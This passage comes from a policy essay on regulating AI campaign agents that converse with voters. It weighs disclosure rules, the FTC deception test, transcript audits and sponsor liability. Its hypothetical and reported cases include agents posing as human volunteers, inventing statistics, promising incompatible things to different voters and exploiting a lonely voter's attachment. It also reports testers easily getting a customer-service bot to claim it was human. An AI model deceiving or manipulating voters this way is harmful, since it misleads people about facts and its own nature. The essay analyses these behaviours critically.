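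A fifth view is that agents need no special rules, because voters can judge a message for themselves, ignore it or ask the other side, and opponents can reply. Few people say this outright about campaign agents, but free-speech advocates make arguments that support it. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, urge caution in regulating bots, because they can also inform, entertain and criticise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that a bot often carries a real person's speech.

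### Does scale change the act or only its effects?

An honest conversation with a voter does not become dishonest because an AI agent holds 9,999 more. Campaigns already post the same letter to a million homes, and nobody thinks the last copy is worse than the first. On this argument, scale changes only the effects, and rules against scale itself, like Brazil's or OpenAI's, forbid harmless conversations along with harmful ones.

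This is right about each conversation but leaves out what the campaign knows. A volunteer who might make a mistake can reasonably hope that she won't. But suppose one in every hundred of an agent's conversations contains a serious error. A campaign that plans 10,000 conversations can expect to mislead about 100 people, and if it knows the error rate and does nothing to lower it, it has accepted misleading them. Scale makes the campaign more culpable because it turns the risk of misleading someone into a near certainty.

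Replacing volunteers with an agent at this scale also removes a safeguard. If a campaign told 500 volunteers to spread a false rumour, some would refuse and one might call a reporter. With an agent, one instruction governs every conversation, and an open model running on the campaign's own computers may not refuse it.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) warns that AI could shift the balance of persuasive power. Cheap agents could help poor campaigns compete with rich ones, as some hope, and still give campaigns more power over voters.

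Like a good canvasser, an AI agent can adapt to the person it is talking to. Critics worry about an agent that keeps whatever tactics work. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) mentions the fear of "hypersuasion", influence that is irresistible and cheap to deploy. Experiments so far have come nowhere near that, since neither picking the most persuasive reply nor using personal data made commercial models much more persuasive.

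Clogger would have advantages that those experiments did not test, because it would keep learning from real voters throughout a campaign and could learn from their actions, such as donating. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour are correlated, so a regulator who tested only how agents change opinions could miss the tactics that get people to act.

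All this supports rules against particular tactics better than a rule against adapting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, so a ban on "manipulative" methods would be hard to apply. A legislature could instead name the tactics it prohibits, such as inventing a deadline or timing an alarming message to a family illness.

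### Does it matter that the agent cannot be persuaded?

A voter who argues with a campaign volunteer might change the volunteer's mind, but an AI agent will keep defending the candidate for as long as she keeps texting. It may seem disrespectful to ask her to reconsider her views in a conversation where only she can change her mind.

But few volunteers switch sides on a doorstep, a paid caller reading from a script has no authority to concede anything, and a television ad can't be persuaded either. Unlike an ad, an agent can ask a voter what worries her and thank her for the answer, which implies that somebody will consider it. As with Ace Parsi's texts in West Virginia, much depends on whether anyone on the campaign reads what she wrote.

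A language model may also concede a point to a voter without affecting the candidate's position. A persistent voter might get it to say that the candidate's housing plan should change. She would think she had won a concession, but the candidate might never hear of it.

None of this shows that agents should stay out of politics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats rational persuasion as generally unproblematic because it respects autonomy, though it can be wrong if it causes harm. Justice's position would also deprive some voters of a conversation they might prefer. In the British half of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study, people who usually avoid talking about politics were relatively more willing to talk with a machine than with a human campaigner. The American results did not clearly show the same pattern.

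### Does a voter need to know that it is a machine?

A voter weighing an accurate case for a candidate might seem to lose nothing by not knowing that a machine is making it. This view fits the finding that labeling a written argument as AI-generated barely makes it less persuasive.

A voter has no time to check many of the factual claims an agent makes, so she has to decide how far to trust the source, and people and language models make different kinds of mistakes. She also has to decide how much to reveal. Someone who would mention her father's illness to a neighbour might not want to type it into a campaign's database.

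Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results suggest that whether a campaigner is a person or a chatbot matters to some decisions but not others. They asked people to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Using a chatbot instead of a person made no significant difference to people's willingness to take part, but they rated the chatbot more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. People were reacting to a short description, so a real conversation might produce different results.

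### The advertising test applied to a conversation

The Federal Trade Commission cannot police campaigns, but its three-part test for deceptive advertising works quite well on an agent's conversation with a voter. A regulator would ask whether anything in the conversation is likely to mislead a reasonable voter, rather than a reasonable consumer, and whether it is material.

The Commission judges an ad by its net impression, so the whole conversation counts. A first name, a chatty tone and a remark about the weather in Milwaukee can together give the impression of a local volunteer, even if the agent never claims to be one. A late admission would not help, just as it did not help the encyclopedia salespeople, because an agent that identifies itself after ten friendly messages has already misled the voter.

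The reasonable voter is harder to define for a private conversation than for an ad, because only one person reads the conversation. A regulator could show sample conversations to people like those the campaign texted and find out whether a significant minority thought the agent was a person. If the campaign aimed its agent at voters in their eighties, the regulator should show the conversations to people in their eighties.

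Materiality is easier to establish. The Commission would presume it if an agent told a voter "yes, I'm a real person", or if a campaign named its agent Sarah to make people think it was a human volunteer. The campaign could reply with evidence that AI labels do not make arguments less persuasive. But the test covers conduct as well as choices, and a voter who knew the truth might stop texting or say less about herself.

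The test has an important gap because it applies only if someone is likely to be misled. An agent that makes a voter feel guilty until she gives in could pass.

### Six cases

The table shows what each position implies. The notice requirement and the limits on methods both include the canvasser's duty to be honest.

| Case | Canvasser's standards | Notice as well | Limits on methods as well | No AI persuasion | Voters and rivals judge |
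|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent that hides being a machine | Wrong if it poses as a person | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed |
| Disclosed agent in the candidate's cloned voice | Acceptable if the candidate stands by it | Acceptable on the same condition | Acceptable if it does not exploit the familiar voice | Wrong | Allowed |
| Disclosed agent that invents a statistic | Wrong if the campaign was careless | Wrong if careless, despite the notice | Wrong if careless | Wrong | Left to rebuttal |
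| Agent that tells voters incompatible things | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Left to exposure |
| Agent that builds on a lonely voter's attachment | Wrong | Wrong, despite the notice | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed |
| AI ad that dramatises a real quotation | Acceptable if fair and plainly staged | Acceptable if also labelled | Acceptable if also labelled | No objection, since nobody is conversing | Allowed |

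Suppose "Sarah from Milwaukee" gives only accurate answers and never mentions that she is software. The canvasser's standards clearly forbid the agent to claim to be human. They leave some doubt about whether it may stay silent, because a human volunteer has no similar fact to reveal. American law mostly permits both the claim and the silence. California's bot law, *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), probably does not cover an agent whose answers are accurate. A stronger California bill, AB 410, passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows. The notice proposed in New Jersey would also cover what a chatbot tells voters about a candidate's positions, according to O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026).

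The case depends on whether the campaign led the voter to think she was texting with a person. A campaign that did so has a poor defence. If the name Sarah changes how people respond, the voter's false belief mattered, and if it doesn't, the campaign loses nothing by dropping the name.

Even when a candidate has agreed to have their voice cloned and the agent says at once that it is AI, a voter may assume that the candidate approved the answers. If the agent promises to keep the voter's local clinic open, whether this is persuasion or manipulation depends on whether the candidate will stand by that promise. The candidate's consent also matters. Schneier and Sanders recall that two challengers to Representative Don Beyer had an AI avatar represent him in a 2024 debate after he declined to take part. Even if the organisers clearly announce such an avatar, it gives answers that the absent politician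 never approved.

According to Political Law Briefing, the federal robocall rules would apply to an AI agent's phone calls, including a duty to offer certain opt-out rights. A call could follow those rules without the voter learning whether the candidate approved the words.

Suppose an agent properly discloses that it is a machine, then tells a voter that crime has risen 40 per cent under the mayor, when no such figure exists. The voter is still misinformed, despite the disclosure. Under the advertising test, the claim is deceptive whatever the campaign intended, and crime figures are clearly material to a choice of mayor. Blame depends on how the campaign handled the agent. A campaign is at fault if it pushed the agent to produce more and more facts and never checked them. If it supplied checked figures, tested the agent and corrected the error, it has acted much as a conscientious campaign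 would with its volunteers.

The law seldom applies to the invented figure, because North Dakota's ban on false political advertising and defamation law both depend on what the campaign knew. Advocates of counter-speech would leave the mayor to correct the figure by publishing the real one, but she can't do that if she never sees the claim.

The fourth agent tells a commuter that the candidate will oppose any rise in fuel tax, and tells an environmentalist that she will support one. A campaign may stress different parts of its platform to different people, but no candidate could keep both of these promises. Making both is wrong under every position that sets standards for agents, and even those who trust voters' judgment need voters to find out about the contradiction. None of the American election laws discussed so far forbids a candidate to contradict herself. The test is whether both statements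 could be true at once. An agent might also contradict itself without being instructed to, by agreeing with whoever is texting. The campaign would then be at fault for not comparing the agent's answers.

An agent that becomes a lonely voter's companion is the hardest case for a test based on deception, because the voter may know that it is a machine and everything it tells her about the candidate may be true. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that "in some cases, we have people talk to our agent for hours", though those people were not necessarily lonely. *AB 410* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites research in which users formed an emotional connection even with a chatbot for ordering coffee.

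American election law has no specific rule on AI agents that befriend voters, and a notice would not solve the problem. People who trust voters' judgment would argue that an adult may choose her own company and that officials should not decide which of her attachments are healthy. That is a good reason not to ban friendly agents. The line should depend on whether the agent uses the voter's attachment to get her vote. An agent that says it would be hurt if she chose the other candidate gives her a bad reason to vote and exploits her need for company. A simple test is whether the agent would treat her just as warmly after she said she was voting for the opponent.

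The last case involves an ad rather than an agent. In it, the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed a synthetic James Talarico reading his old posts. A human canvasser may read an opponent's words aloud, so every position allows accurate quotation. But under the reasoning in the Rapid Shave case, genuine words would not excuse a fake performance presented as real. A prominent label could correct the impression that the performance is real, but it could not undo the effect of a sneer Talarico never gave or a sentence taken out of context.

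State laws differ on this ad much as they did on Ken Paxton's. Whether the ad was fair depends on whether it kept the meaning of the posts and whether viewers understood that Talarico had not performed them. Unlike the agents' private texts, the ad was public, so Talarico could answer it, which makes the case for leaving matters to counter-speech much stronger here.

### Remedies and their costs

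The easiest remedy is to tell voters that they are texting with a machine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this notice relatively simple to program, because the software can send it before the person has written anything. Making sure that the agent never later claims to be human takes more testing. The committee describes Bland AI's customer-service bot, which was instructed to disclose that it was AI, but testers easily got it to pose as a human in a mock call from a dermatologist's office.

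Sponsor details would add a few words to a notice. Fung and Lessig also suggest a stronger notice, telling the voter that a machine predicts this message will raise her chance of supporting the candidate by 0.0002 per cent. Few people could use that number. Knowing that the campaign had used their personal data would probably help them more.

The committee's amendments to AB 410's notice rule exempted bots with some form of human oversight, so a campaign could perhaps have avoided the notice by having a volunteer glance at each reply and press "send". A rule that applied whenever software composed most of the replies would close that gap.

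A notice rule also carries constitutional risk. In a letter about AB 410, EFF argued that labelling all bots, even harmless ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The committee replied that courts often examine disclosure rules less strictly, and that a bot could discuss anything it liked once it had identified itself as a bot. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been less lenient towards disclosure rules. But if the law is limited to politics, it can appear to target political speech. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on the 2018 law, recommends expanding that law's commercial provisions to avoid this.

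Critics of labelling also worry that it could harm anonymous speakers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that badly drafted rules could threaten online anonymity and lead to the removal of lawful human speech. Lamo and Calo think enforcement could unmask people, since officials would have to find out who was behind an account. This is a serious objection to labelling every account on a social network, but a much weaker one to a rule for registered political committees, which already have to identify themselves. Such a rule would, however, miss unregistered groups and anonymous fraudsters.

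Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what an agent writes. The committee quotes Cass Sunstein's view that AI has no free-speech rights of its own, but that restricting it might violate people's rights. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices itself. Careful control of an agent therefore strengthens a campaign's claim to constitutional protection, but it also leaves the campaign with less excuse for what the agent tells voters.

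Stored transcripts would let somebody find the invented statistic and the incompatible promises. Text costs very little to keep, and Carroll already recommends records that staff can review. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Published transcripts would expose what voters had confided about their debts, their health or a dying parent, and removing names would not always hide who they were. Letting officials of one party read the other party's conversations with voters would also be politically dangerous.

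A safer arrangement would give each voter a copy of her own conversation and let an independent auditor examine a random sample under a duty of confidentiality. Campaigns could also publish their agents' instructions and source material, which need not contain any personal data. Reporters and opponents could then respond to what the agents were told to say, so even people who prefer counter-speech to regulation have a reason to support disclosure. Campaigns would object to revealing their strategy, and a court might rule that the state cannot force them to.

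Requiring an agent's claims to be accurate carries the greatest constitutional risk. Courts have struck down general bans on campaign lies, and an agent makes too many claims for officials to judge them all. A duty limited to voting dates, places and eligibility would be much safer, since officials can check those facts and a mistake could cause someone to lose her vote. For other errors, a state could encourage campaigns to send a correction to everyone who received the false claim. This would be cheap because the campaign already has their phone numbers, and it would reach people a public rebuttal would miss.

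Making sponsors liable would give campaigns a reason to do these things. If a campaign were liable for every false sentence, it would probably stop using agents, and courts would be unlikely to accept such a rule for political speech. But if it were liable only for errors it knew about, it would have a reason never to read the transcripts. A legislature could address both problems by treating a deliberate failure to test or monitor an agent as evidence of recklessness, and by protecting campaigns that take reasonable precautions and correct their mistakes. Carroll's own list of precautions is a sensible start: approved source material, records that staff can check, and a person to take over when a voter asks something sensitive.
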